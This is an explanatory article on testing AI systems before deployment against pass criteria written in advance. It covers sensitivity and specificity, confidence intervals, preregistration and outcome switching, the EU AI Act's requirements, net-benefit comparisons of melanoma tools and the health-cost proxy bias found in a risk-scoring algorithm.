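# Testing AI systems before deployment against pass criteria fixed in advance

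## What it means to test an AI system against a pass criterion

Pre-deployment testing means examining an AI system before anyone relies on it. A hospital may test software that looks for tumours in scans, a city may test a model that sorts benefit applications, and a carmaker may test a system that steers. A pass criterion is a rule for deciding whether the results are good enough. It specifies what the testers will measure and on which cases, what value the system must reach, how sure the testers must be that the system has reached that value, and what happens if it passes or fails. The developer, a buyer or a regulator writes the rule down before the results come in, which the European Union's AI Act requires for systems it classes as high-risk.

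Writing a pass criterion is difficult, mostly because the harm or benefit that people care about is hard to measure. Testers can easily calculate the share of correct answers on a set of stored examples, but that share may be only loosely related to the harm or benefit.

### Functional tests and performance tests

A functional test checks whether a system does what its specification requires. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (Boban, 2025), a testing framework for UK government departments, gives the example of a benefit for people with an income below £20,000 and savings below £5,000. Testers try an applicant who meets both conditions, one who meets only one, one who meets neither, and one who earns exactly £20,000. Each case has one right answer, and any wrong answer means the programmers have a bug to fix.

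A performance test measures how well a system does its job, how often, and for whom. (Software engineers, Boban among them, often reserve the phrase for tests of speed and load. In medicine and machine learning it usually refers to the quality of the output.)

EU law requires both kinds of test for the drowsiness warning systems in new cars, which monitor the steering or the car's position in its lane for signs of a sleepy driver. The European Commission does not call these systems AI, but they pose the same testing problem. Under its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021), the manufacturer supplies a test that should trigger a warning, and an outside technical service runs it. The system passes if it gives one warning, and if it gives none, the service may repeat the test up to two times. A pass shows that the system can give a warning but not how many sleepy drivers it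 would miss, so the manufacturer must also run trials with human drivers and count the misses.

Programmers write a benefit rule line by line, but a system that learns from data picks up patterns from examples, and a pattern that holds for most cases will fail for some. Two moles can look identical in a photograph when only one is malignant, and no extra programming will let a system tell them apart from the photograph alone. The criterion for such a system is therefore usually a rate. ISTQB's *Certified Tester AI-Testing Syllabus* (2026), the course material of an international body that certifies software testers, teaches candidates to expect a certain rate of error and to write statistical criteria. FINOS's *System Acceptance Testing*, guidance for financial institutions, says that the goal for ordinary software is often for 100% of test cases to pass, while a lower share is likely to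 be acceptable for applications built on language models.

Language models also add randomness. The same request can succeed on one run and fail on the next, even if the system hasn't changed. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes correctness for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using software tools, as "distributional rather than point-valued". A tester therefore learns little from running a case once, and *Statement 26* of the Australian government's AI standard suggests repeating a test case and setting a minimum for the results. An agent that completes 90% of its tasks might fail the same tenth of them every time, or it might fail any task one time in ten. The difference matters because a user can deal with the second kind of failure by trying again.

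### Four outcomes and the measures built on them

When a system sorts cases into two groups, each case has one of four outcomes, depending on which group it belongs in and which group the system puts it in. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a system examines photographs of moles from 10,000 people, one mole each, and flags the suspicious ones for a dermatologist. Twenty of the moles are melanomas.

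| | System flags the mole | System does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma (20) | 18 true positives | 2 false negatives |
| No melanoma (9,980) | 499 false positives | 9,481 true negatives |

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the system catches, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Machine-learning researchers call it recall. Specificity is the share of non-cases that the system correctly leaves unflagged, here 9,481 of 9,980, or 95%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 18 of 517, or about 3.5%. Precision is low because harmless moles outnumber melanomas by 499 to one, so most flags are false alarms even though the system wrongly flags only one harmless mole in twenty.

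Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, which for this system is 95%. A system that never flagged anything would miss all twenty melanomas and still be 99.8% accurate. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about a real skin cancer app that was advertised as 99.8% accurate. The app may be good, but that figure is not evidence that it is.

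### The parts of a pass criterion

"The system must be 95% accurate" is therefore a bad specification, yet ISTQB's syllabus includes "accuracy of 95% for an image recognition system" among its example criteria. The mole system would just about meet that criterion, and the system that never flags anything would meet it comfortably.

The first fix is to replace accuracy with sensitivity and specificity and set a minimum for each, so that a developer cannot make up for missed melanomas with correct answers about harmless moles.

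The criterion also names the test population, the people or cases on which the testers will measure the system. Accuracy measured on one kind of case may not hold for another. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as "98 percent" accurate. According to the agency's complaint, independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text, and the model behind the product could effectively classify only academic writing. For the mole system, the criterion might name adults who consult a general practitioner about a mole, with photos taken on the practices' own phones. None of these patients should appear in the training data, even in a different picture. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues recommend considering a split by patient when one person has contributed several images, since the aim is to predict performance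 on new patients. For a system that acts, such as an automated car, a set of driving scenarios takes the place of the population.

To judge whether 85% or 95% is good, the buyer needs a reference performance to compare the system with. The right reference depends on the system's role. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that if the mole system will replace yearly check-ups by a dermatologist, it has to do better than dermatologists. If it only supplements visits to a general practitioner, less may be enough. In that case, if practitioners now refer 80% of the melanomas they see, the buyer could set the acceptance limit, the value that the system must reach, at 85%.

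The system in the table caught 18 of 20 melanomas, or 90%, which meets the limit, but with so few cases luck plays a large part. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true sensitivities that fit the result, runs from about 68% to 99%. A criterion should therefore state the confidence it requires, for instance that the lower end of the interval must be above the limit. Under that rule the system fails, and its developer would need to test it on many more melanomas to find out whether its true sensitivity is high enough.

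The last part of the specification is the consequence of the test result, which can be release, refusal, or something in between. In Boban's framework, the testers may recommend deployment, deployment with conditions, or rework.

> The test covers adults who consult a general practitioner about a mole. The moles are photographed with the practices' own phones and do not appear in the training data. The system must flag more than 85% of melanomas (practitioners now refer 80%) and leave more than 90% of harmless moles unflagged. For each result, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval must be above the limit. If either result falls short, the developer does not release the system.

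It is much longer than "95% accurate", and a developer can fail it.

Real criteria are seldom this simple. For the drowsiness warnings, the European Commission requires tests with at least ten drivers, none of whom helped develop the system. The tests must take place both by day and by night unless light doesn't affect the system. The drivers rate their own sleepiness about every five minutes. The system counts as effective if its average sensitivity is above 40%, or if the lower end of a 90% confidence interval is above 20%. The Commission based these low figures on the state of the technology because it wanted a level that was "realistic and attainable".

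All six parts are there, more or less, but two are weak. A manufacturer who takes the 40% route needs no confidence interval. With ten drivers who each become drowsy once in a simulator, five timely warnings are enough, and a system whose true sensitivity was only 30% would pass about 15% of the time. There is also no numerical limit on false alarms, only a general duty to minimise errors, so a car that warned its driver every few minutes would score well on sensitivity.

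Most releases depend on several criteria at once, so the release rule has to specify how they combine. Under the procedure in *MERCI Cards* (2026), a framework for evaluating language models in high-stakes fields, a system must meet a limit on every dimension of quality, because a good average can hide a failure on one of them. Pollanen (2026), in *The Price of Correlated Tests*, calculates that requiring a pass on every test can reject most good models. If each of 20 independent tests wrongly fails a good model 5% of the time, only 36% of good models pass all 20. In the same example, requiring only 15 passes accepts nearly every good model, and more than 99% of the models released are sound. This result depends on the tests erring independently. When they tend to miss the same flaws, even requiring all 20 passes may leave fewer than 99% of released models sound.

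The two positions conflict less than it seems, because Pollanen's tests are all noisy indicators of one underlying requirement, and he excludes requirements that are each mandatory in their own right. Accuracy and privacy are both mandatory for a medical chatbot, for example, so if it answers correctly but leaks patients' names, it isn't useful to say that it passed one test out of two.

### Three things called a threshold

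People who work on AI testing use the word "threshold" for three different things, sometimes in the same document. One is the acceptance limit, the value a measure must reach for the system to pass, such as the 40% average sensitivity for drowsiness warnings.

A decision cut-off is a setting inside the system, the score above which it flags a case or acts. For example, a model that Amsterdam tried out on welfare applications had a cut-off of 0.56. The "drowsiness threshold" in the drowsiness regulation is also a cut-off: the car must warn the driver by the time they reach level 8 on a nine-point sleepiness scale ("sleepy, some effort to keep awake"). Lowering a cut-off makes a system flag more cases, so sensitivity rises or stays the same and specificity falls or stays the same. Test results therefore hold only for the cut-off used in the test, and if the developer changes it afterwards,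 the system counts as a different one for the purposes of the criterion.

A capability threshold is a level of ability in an advanced AI model that triggers extra safeguards. An example is the ability to give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. Reaching a capability threshold is a reason for the developer to delay release until the safeguards are ready, unlike reaching an acceptance limit, which clears the model for release.

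### Who sets the criteria, and at which stages

The developer often sets the pass criterion. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), a study of release decisions for a language-model application, the developers set one minimum score at 80% because earlier runs had scored about 92–95% and they wanted a margin. A minimum chosen this way will catch a new version that is much worse than the old one, but past scores cannot show whether 80% is good enough for the users.

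Buyers and users can also take part. FINOS advises financial institutions to have business owners, end-users, risk managers and compliance staff agree on the criteria together before testing begins. Regulators sometimes set the number themselves, as with the drowsiness warnings, and other jurisdictions can then adopt it. In 2026 the UN's World Forum for vehicle regulations voted 35 to none to adopt a regulation based on the EU's, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System* (2026). More often, regulators do not specify a number. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy", and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the technical standards now in preparation to leave the hard choices to providers.

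Sometimes nobody sets a pass criterion. *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues, 2026) follows a project to sort citizens' proposals by theme on Brazil's national participation platform, which holds more than 60,000 proposals. One participant had hoped the system would be right most of the time, but conceded that the team never settled what share of correct answers would count as "a high hit rate". Domain experts looked at a sample and found the results "still very far off", which gave the engineers no figure to aim for.

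Testing before release usually moves in stages from cheap, harmless tests to slow, realistic ones. In a laboratory test, the system works through stored cases whose right answers the testers know. In a simulation, the system's actions have consequences in an artificial world, so a simulated car that brakes late can hit something. The simulator also needs checking. For example, the European Commission accepts simulator trials of drowsiness warnings if the manufacturer documents how the simulator differs from real driving.

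In a silent trial, the system runs on live cases while staff work as before, without seeing its output. Its mistakes therefore hurt nobody, and it cannot influence the staff decisions that testers compare with its output. For the drowsiness trials, the Commission similarly recommends muting the warning, since an audible one might rouse the driver before the next sleepiness rating. The last stage is a limited pilot with real users at a few sites and somebody ready to step in.

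Each stage can have its own criterion, because each can reveal something that the one before could not. A test on stored photographs can measure how many melanomas a system flags, but only a pilot can show whether doctors act on the flags. The later stages can also easily go unfinished. The Brazilian team expected to compare the predictions of another model, built for content moderation, with the moderators' own decisions, but "we never got feedback from them," a team member told Ferreira and colleagues.

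## Why criteria are fixed before the results are known

A developer who has already seen the results can usually find a way to read them as a pass. The case for writing the pass criterion first has three premises:

1. Test results allow several defensible readings, some more favourable than others.
2. The people who do the reading often want to release the system.
3. A rule written before the results come in leaves them no reading to choose.

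Choosing a measure after seeing the results makes a worthless system much more likely to look good. Suppose such a system has a 5% chance of looking good on any one measure, and its developer calculates 20 independent measures. The chance that it looks bad on all of them is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so it has about a 64% chance of looking good on at least one. If the developer had named a single measure beforehand, the chance would have stayed at 5%. The developer could also have named all 20 beforehand and made each limit so strict that a worthless system had only a 0.25% chance of meeting it, which would have kept the chance of meeting at least one at about 5%.

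The 64% figure is too high for real measures, which overlap because testers calculate many of them from the same cases. But besides choosing the measure after seeing the results, a developer can drop awkward cases, reword a prompt or rerun a failed test.

### How well the premises hold up

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how widely results can vary between defensible versions of the same experiment. The experiment tested language models for anchoring, the human tendency to shift an estimate towards a number just seen. Vaccaro combined nine models with different prompts, questions, ways of presenting the number and rules for outliers, which gave 2,430 versions. On the scale used, zero means no anchoring, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. Results ranged from below zero to above 1, so a researcher could have picked a reasonable set-up and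 reported that models anchor as people do, that they don't anchor, or that their estimates shift away from the number.

Some of that spread reflects real differences between the nine models, and a developer testing one system for release cannot swap in another. But the developer can still choose the prompts, the questions and how to treat outliers, and a small decision about scoring can change the result. *IatroBench* (2026), a test of what language models leave out of their medical answers, registered a plan to average the scores within each scenario and exclude empty responses. In the actual analysis, the researchers scored responses one by one and gave GPT-5.2's empty ones an omission score of 4. Under the registered plan, five of the six models show the predicted omissions, and GPT-5.2 falls just short. Readers can see this only because the researchers published a table of their departures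 from the plan.

A developer testing its own system has an obvious reason to want it to pass. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that the AI Act lets most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance. Reputation can be as strong a motive as sales. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) describes how researchers at Cornell University's Food and Brand Lab tried one analysis after another on the same data until they had a publishable finding about eating habits. Journals retracted 18 of the lab's papers, and its director resigned. This can happen without anyone cheating, because an honest developer who sees a disappointing result will think of reasons to doubt it, but is less likely to look for reasons to doubt a good one.

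The weakest premise in the argument for fixing criteria in advance is that the rule leaves no choices to make once the results are known. This is true only if the rule is complete and the people who wrote it did not know the results at the time.

Criteria for language models are hard to make complete because people write most of them in ordinary prose, which is easy to reinterpret. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes one way to leave less room for reinterpretation. Before collecting any data, the researchers lock a file containing their predictions, the pass and fail criteria for every stage, the exact prompts and the scripts that judge the answers. Their software also stops if a provider's reply comes from a different model version than the one they named.

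When a test is quick, it is harder to guarantee that the people setting the criteria do not already know the results. A drug trial takes years, but a developer can test a language model in an afternoon, write down a criterion that the model has already met, and then run the test again for the record. Vaccaro discusses an argument by Horton and colleagues that preregistration, publicly committing to a plan before collecting data, has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments make it easier to search for a favourable set-up, and so make commitment more necessary. That seems right, but cheap experiments also make it easier to search first and commit afterwards. Vaccaro's template therefore asks researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, though this depends on their honesty.

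As a remedy, Thomas and colleagues propose that researchers commit to a plan and then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards. This depends less on honesty, because the researchers cannot have already tried the plan on that model. To test the idea, the team built two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models looked for AI-written text among peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. In the other, they judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, with the later day lower about half the time. The team tried 11 set-ups on 20 models. When a set-up produced a false effect on one model, it did not produce one on the next model in 73.9% of cases in the first task and 72.7% in the second.

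The second figure is weak evidence that the protocol stops deliberate manipulation. The team counted an effect whenever a model picked the later day in at least 53 of 100 pairs, and a model guessing at random would do that about 31% of the time. A lucky result would therefore fail to repeat about 69% of the time anyway. The protocol does stop lucky results, which is useful.

A developer that wants to release a particular model cannot wait for the next one, but it can test the model on cases that nobody on its staff has seen. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) supplies such cases through a voluntary programme (Defense One, 2026). The programme tests models on image-analysis tasks with "blind" data, which NIST does not intend for training.

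### Evidence from clinical trials

Medicine has tried setting criteria in advance for longer than the AI field has. Since 2000, researchers have been able to register a trial in the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov before it starts and name its primary outcome, the measure used to judge whether the treatment worked.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none had been registered in advance, and 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. All 25 later trials had been registered in advance, and only two (8%) found a benefit.

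Twelve of the 25 later trials also found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If the researchers had been free to choose the measure after seeing the results, nearly half of the trials could have reported a success, which is not far from the earlier rate.

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate registration from everything else that changed around 2000, and Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the fall. They did check some other explanations. Later trials were no more likely than earlier ones to compare a drug with an effective rival instead of a placebo. Industry support was common among the later trials (23 of 25), but it should have produced more successes. They could not rule out that ordinary care had improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add, or that the institute's closer involvement made a difference.

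The measures also changed, but this explains little of the fall in the success rate. Ten of the 17 early successes were on measures such as blood pressure, weight or artery width, which are easier to shift than deaths and heart attacks, and only four of the later trials had a primary outcome of that kind. Yet even among trials whose primary outcome included deaths or events such as heart attacks, successes fell from 7 of 14 in the early period to 1 of 21 in the later one, according to a count from Kaplan and Irvin's tables.

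Registering an outcome does not guarantee that researchers will report it. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) compared all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015 with the protocol or registry entry from before each trial began. Outcomes that researchers had openly changed counted as correctly reported, but 58 of the 67 papers still had discrepancies that called for a correction. That count includes minor outcomes, so a better guide is the share of primary outcomes reported correctly, which was 76%. The papers also added an average of about five undeclared new outcomes each. An earlier review that Goldacre and colleagues cite found that outcome switching favoured significant results in half of the trials checked for this.

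The team wrote to the journals about all 58 papers. The journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none, although all five journals had endorsed the reporting rules.

The problem extends beyond those six weeks. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023), a review of 89 articles, estimates that 29% to 37% of studies have at least one discrepancy in a primary outcome, though many of the articles did not record whether the researchers had disclosed it. *Completeness and consistency of primary outcome reporting in COVID-19 publications* found discrepancies in 45 of 102 comparisons, none of which the researchers had justified. Reminders may not help much. The 2023 review mentions a trial that sent peer reviewers the registration information for the study they were judging and found no effect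 on discrepancies.

A registry lets people detect switched criteria, but it doesn't prevent the switch. For an AI system, somebody has to compare the results with the written criterion and be able to stop the release.

### Objections and replies

Fixing a criterion in advance does not prevent a developer from choosing a lenient one. The developers who set a minimum of 80% because earlier versions had scored 92–95% did so before the deciding run. A written reason for the limit helps, because outsiders can criticise it while there is still time to change the limit. Under *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme for reporting AI evaluations, testers also record before the run how well they expect the system to do compared with a baseline. If a developer records an expected score of 93% and a limit of 80%, readers can see that the test is unlikely to block deployment.

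Another objection is that developers know least at the start, so early criteria will be bad. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one AI developer's policy on dangerous abilities for which limits are not yet clear. "Instead of prespecifying particular thresholds and safeguards today", the company promises to keep assessing the risks and to set the limits in a later version of the policy. That may be more honest than inventing a number, but it lets the company choose the limits after seeing what its models can do.

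This objection doesn't apply to most systems, though, because the criterion has to be fixed only before the deciding test, not at the start of the project. A developer can spend months on trial runs, learn from them which measures make sense, and then write the criterion just before testing the system on cases not used in those runs. The makers of a system for detecting diabetic eye disease likewise separated development from the deciding test by locking the system before its main trial. *Evaluate*, the testing part of the Australian government's AI standard, similarly allows informal testing throughout development but requires a fixed version for formal testing, which decides whether an agency deploys the system.

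Some adjustments can be part of the plan. Vaccaro's template lets researchers write that if accuracy in the pilot is above 90%, they will switch to harder questions from a reserve set. Because they wrote the rule first, they cannot decide to keep the easy questions after seeing the pilot results.

Testing also reveals failures that nobody listed. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes comprehensive testing as no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because their output is unpredictable and small changes in the input can alter it. Unexpected results are therefore normal. Suppose that the mole system meets both of its limits, but a tester notices that it misses every melanoma next to a tattoo. Meeting the limits does not oblige the developer to release it. It is best to treat a pass criterion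 as a minimum, so that an unexpected failure can stop a release but an unexpected strength cannot make up for a missed limit. This asymmetry is deliberate, because the developer has a motive to find strengths. The next round of testing can include a criterion for melanomas next to tattoos, with new photographs, because the ones that revealed the problem are now exploratory data.

Sometimes a criterion turns out to be wrong. When the physics researchers find a flaw in the locked file, they leave it unedited so that the original stays available for comparison. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) has a stricter rule that downgrades every claim in the study to "descriptive only" if any deviation from the plan is recorded. Its researchers deviated once and gave up their verdicts. Such a strict rule protects readers, but gives researchers a reason not to record small deviations.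 For most releases, a dated amendment with a stated reason seems a better compromise, at least if the developer makes it before seeing the results. Whether to change a criterion afterwards is a harder question, and the answer depends on who has the authority to decide.

### What laws and official guidance require

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to define their test criteria in advance. Under Article 9(8), in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, they must test a system before it goes on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. The original proposal had "preliminarily defined", which can also mean provisionally defined. "Probabilistic threshold" most naturally means an acceptance limit expressed as a rate, such as detecting 85% of melanomas.

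The Act sets no numerical limit. Article 9(5) requires the residual risk, the risk left after all safeguards are in place, to be "judged to be acceptable", but doesn't specify who judges it. Article 9 also doesn't require the provider to publish its criterion or file it with anyone, so it creates no equivalent of a trial registry. A provider could set a lenient limit and still comply, as long as it could defend the limit as appropriate.

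Article 15, which requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", does not fill the gap. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that "accuracy" here means how well the system does its job, not the share of correct answers. Providers must at least list and justify their measures in the technical documentation, and state the accuracy they expect overall and for the relevant groups of people.

European standards bodies are drafting a standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2. It will cover how to select, measure and validate metrics, but it probably won't set limits for them. Following the standard will be voluntary, but once the EU has adopted it, providers who follow it will be presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the AI Act.

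None of these duties applies yet. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments in force since July have moved the start date for duties on the Act's list of high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The list includes uses in education, law enforcement and public services, so it would probably cover a model that sorts benefit applications. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, which would probably apply to the mole system. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation* (2026) gives delays in preparing standards as one reason for the changes.

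In the United States, NIST's guidance is voluntary. Its profile for generative AI includes an action, reproduced by the Secure Controls Framework, that tells organisations to "establish minimum thresholds for performance or assurance criteria" and to review them when they make the "go/no-go" decision on deployment. Like the AI Act, the action does not specify the thresholds. NIST is still working out how to run the tests. In early 2026, its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* asked for comments on draft guidance for language-model benchmarks and said that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

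The Department of Defense puts more weight on timing. In its guidebook, it wants testers to join a project early and work with the people who write the requirements, so that a realistic test programme could check each requirement. A requirement that a system be "reliable in all weather" would give testers nothing to measure, and they would find this out too late if they first read it when the system arrived.

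The Australian standard also warns that systems which keep learning in use can change their behaviour without a new version number or a formal test. The agency may then be running a system that would no longer meet the criterion it passed, so the standard calls for more rigorous monitoring after deployment.

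## Choosing a measure that reflects the harm

A developer can fix a criterion in advance, keep to it, and still release a harmful system because the criterion measured the wrong thing. To avoid this, it helps to start from the harm and work towards a number:

1. Name who gets hurt and how.
2. Find the system error that leads to the harm.
3. Find an event that testers can observe when the error occurs.
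4. Choose the quantity to count.

The mole system harms a patient when it fails to flag a melanoma and the cancer spreads because treatment comes too late. Testers can observe this error when a pathologist finds cancer in a mole that the system did not flag. The measure to use is therefore sensitivity, the share of confirmed melanomas that the system flags.

Each step leaves something out. A false alarm can leave someone with a harmless mole worrying for weeks and end in a scar, so false alarms need their own measure. Late treatment can also have other causes, for instance if the system flags a melanoma but the clinic has no free appointment for four months. Pathologists examine only the moles that doctors remove, and doctors rarely remove a mole that looks harmless to them and to the system. Some missed melanomas are therefore never counted, which makes the measured sensitivity too high.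 Sensitivity also gives every melanoma equal weight. A system that missed only the fastest-growing tenth would score 90%, though most of the deaths might come from that tenth.

*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) suggests asking of any AI safety test what it measured and which claims that measurement supports. A model's ability to spot errors that testers have planted in published laboratory protocols is not direct evidence that it can help someone rescue a failed experiment, though the two abilities may overlap.

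### Comparing two melanoma tools

Suppose a hospital tests two tools on 10,000 photographs of skin lesions, 100 of which show melanomas. For comparison, it also tests a program that always answers "benign".

| | Melanomas caught (of 100) | False alarms (of 9,900) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "benign" | 0 | 0 | 99% |
| Tool A | 95 | 990 | 90.1% |
| Tool B | 85 | 396 | 95.9% |

The useless tool ranks first on accuracy and tool A ranks last, because accuracy counts a missed melanoma and a needless referral as one error each. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices behind any claim that a system is accurate enough: which measures to use, how to balance them, which data to measure them on, and what value is good enough. Each choice can change which system looks best, and here changing the first two is enough to reverse the ranking.

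Tool A catches ten more melanomas than tool B and raises 594 more false alarms, or about 59 for each extra melanoma. It is therefore the better tool for anyone who thinks missing one melanoma is worse than 59 needless referrals.

Medical statisticians express this comparison as net benefit:

Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

TP is the number of melanomas caught, FP the number of false alarms and n the number of lesions. The judgement about harms sets p, the probability of melanoma at which a doctor would be equally willing to refer the patient or not.

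The formula includes p because it determines how much a false alarm counts relative to a melanoma caught. Let G be the gain from catching a melanoma and L the loss from a needless referral. If a mole has probability p of being a melanoma, referring the patient brings an expected gain of p × G and an expected loss of (1 − p) × L. At the point of indifference the two are equal, so L/G = p/(1 − p). The formula counts each melanoma caught as one unit of benefit, so it subtracts p/(1 − p) units for each false alarm, which is 1/19 of a unit when p is 5%. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* gives the same ratio in reverse, with leaving the disease untreated being 19 times worse than an unnecessary treatment.

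Tool A has the higher net benefit when

95/n − (990/n) × p/(1 − p) > 85/n − (396/n) × p/(1 − p),

which simplifies to p/(1 − p) < 10/594, or p below about 1.7%. A doctor who would refer a patient with a one-in-a-hundred chance of melanoma should therefore prefer A, and one who would wait until the chance was one in twenty should prefer B.

The next table gives the net benefit per 10,000 lesions for three views of how bad a missed melanoma is. It also includes two policies that need no tool, because *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* counts a tool as clinically useful only if it beats both.

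| One missed melanoma is as bad as | p | Refer nobody | Tool B | Tool A | Refer everybody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 needless referral | 50% | 0 | −311 | −895 | −9,800 |
| 19 needless referrals | 5% | 0 | 64 | 43 | −421 |
| 99 needless referrals | 1% | 0 | 81 | 85 | 0 |

The top row ranks the options exactly as accuracy does, because accuracy here is net benefit at p = 50% divided by 10,000, plus 0.99, the share of lesions that are harmless. Anyone who compares the tools by accuracy is treating a missed melanoma as no worse than a needless referral, probably without noticing. At the other extreme, referring everybody beats tool A only if a missed melanoma is worse than 1,782 needless referrals.

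Few doctors have a value of p in mind. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (2016) recommends asking them how many patients they would send for a biopsy, at most, to find one cancer. An answer of 20 means 19 needless biopsies per cancer, so p is 5%. Because answers differ, researchers usually plot net benefit over a range of p, which gives a decision curve. Medical papers label the horizontal axis "threshold probability", but it is unrelated to an acceptance limit. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg propose calling it "preference" in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*.

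A hospital choosing between tools A and B doesn't need to know exactly how many needless referrals are as bad as one missed melanoma. A dermatologist who says 100 and one who says 500 would choose the same tool.

The developer should fix the relevant range of p beforehand, like the rest of the criterion. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* does this for a model that reads cell samples. Its curve runs from 5% to 95%, but the researchers had committed to interpreting only the part from 5% to 30%. A missed cancer counts as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary follow-up at 5%, and 2.3 times as bad at 30%.

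### Weighing unlike harms

Some people object to putting such harms on one scale. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that using any factor for the relative importance of errors means assuming that a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health system, which is ethically controversial. The gains and losses in the formula are also unknown in most applications and impossible to measure, according to *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*. A doctor who answers "20 biopsies" may not have had a number in mind before being asked.

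The usual reply is that a hospital cannot avoid weighing the harms, because it does so whenever it sets a limit. If it requires a sensitivity of at least 90%, tool A passes and tool B fails, so the hospital accepts 594 extra false alarms to detect ten more melanomas. Requiring a specificity of at least 95% reverses the result, so the hospital avoids those false alarms but misses the ten melanomas. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues make the same point about developers who report several measures separately instead of combining them, because they still have to weigh the harms when they set a limit for each measure.

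Ready-made combined measures also contain exchange rates, but these are harder to see. Tool A scores higher on balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity (92.5% to 90.5%), while tool B scores higher on the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity (0.29 to 0.16). A does better on balanced accuracy because that measure gives one missed melanoma the same weight as 99 false alarms. This rate comes from the set of photographs, which contains 99 harmless lesions for every melanoma. If half the photographs had shown melanomas, the rate would have been one to one. Raising the F-score's β setting gives sensitivity more weight, but the effect is not linear. With these two tools, β has to exceed about 6.8 before A scores higher, which is hard to guess from the figure of 59 referrals.

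The reply does not fully answer the objection. Choosing tool A implies that detecting ten melanomas matters more than avoiding 594 needless referrals, but not that the hospital has a general exchange rate between deaths and inconvenience. The hospital may believe that it owes people with melanoma a good chance of detection. Even so, it would presumably limit how many needless referrals it would accept. At 5,000 needless referrals per melanoma, patients with other urgent problems would be waiting behind people with nothing wrong, and the harms on each side would be more similar. A reasonable compromise is to keep separate limits for sensitivity and specificity, and to publish the exchange rate they imply so that people can object to it.

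Developers of language models face a similar trade-off, because a model that refuses more dangerous requests will often refuse more harmless ones too. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a Safety Index that combines both kinds of refusal. Any such index implies that some number of refused harmless requests is as bad as one answered dangerous request. A school and a chemistry laboratory would probably choose different numbers, so both would do better to look at the two refusal rates separately.

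### Health cost as a stand-in for illness

A proxy is a measurable quantity that testers use in place of the harm or benefit they care about. A well-known example of a bad proxy comes from American health care, where health systems use risk scores from commercial software to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used product of this kind, which affected millions of patients.

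*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* compared Black and White patients who had the same score. If the score had tracked illness, the two groups would have been about equally sick, but the Black patients had considerably more signs of uncontrolled illness. The software predicted future health-care costs, and because of unequal access to care, the health system spent less on Black patients than on White patients who were just as ill. The paper estimates that removing the disparity would raise the percentage of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

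The harm in this case is that a sick person gets no extra help because the software gives them too low a score. The problem starts when the developer chooses what to record, because bills record only illness that somebody treated. A pass criterion based on how well the software predicted costs would not have revealed this, since the better it predicted costs, the more closely it would have reproduced the gap in spending.

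*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional check of validity would have approved cost as a reliable measure and cleared the model. That is true of a check on whether cost reflects the use of care. But Obermeyer's team found the problem with a quite ordinary check, which was to compare the score with a more direct sign of illness, separately for each group. Any developer with access to medical records could do the same before release. (Which measure of fairness to apply to the groups is a further question.)

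*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that the study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre, and that the researchers warned the findings might not apply elsewhere. The researchers also developed a corrected algorithm using a better measure, and it was both fairer and more accurate.

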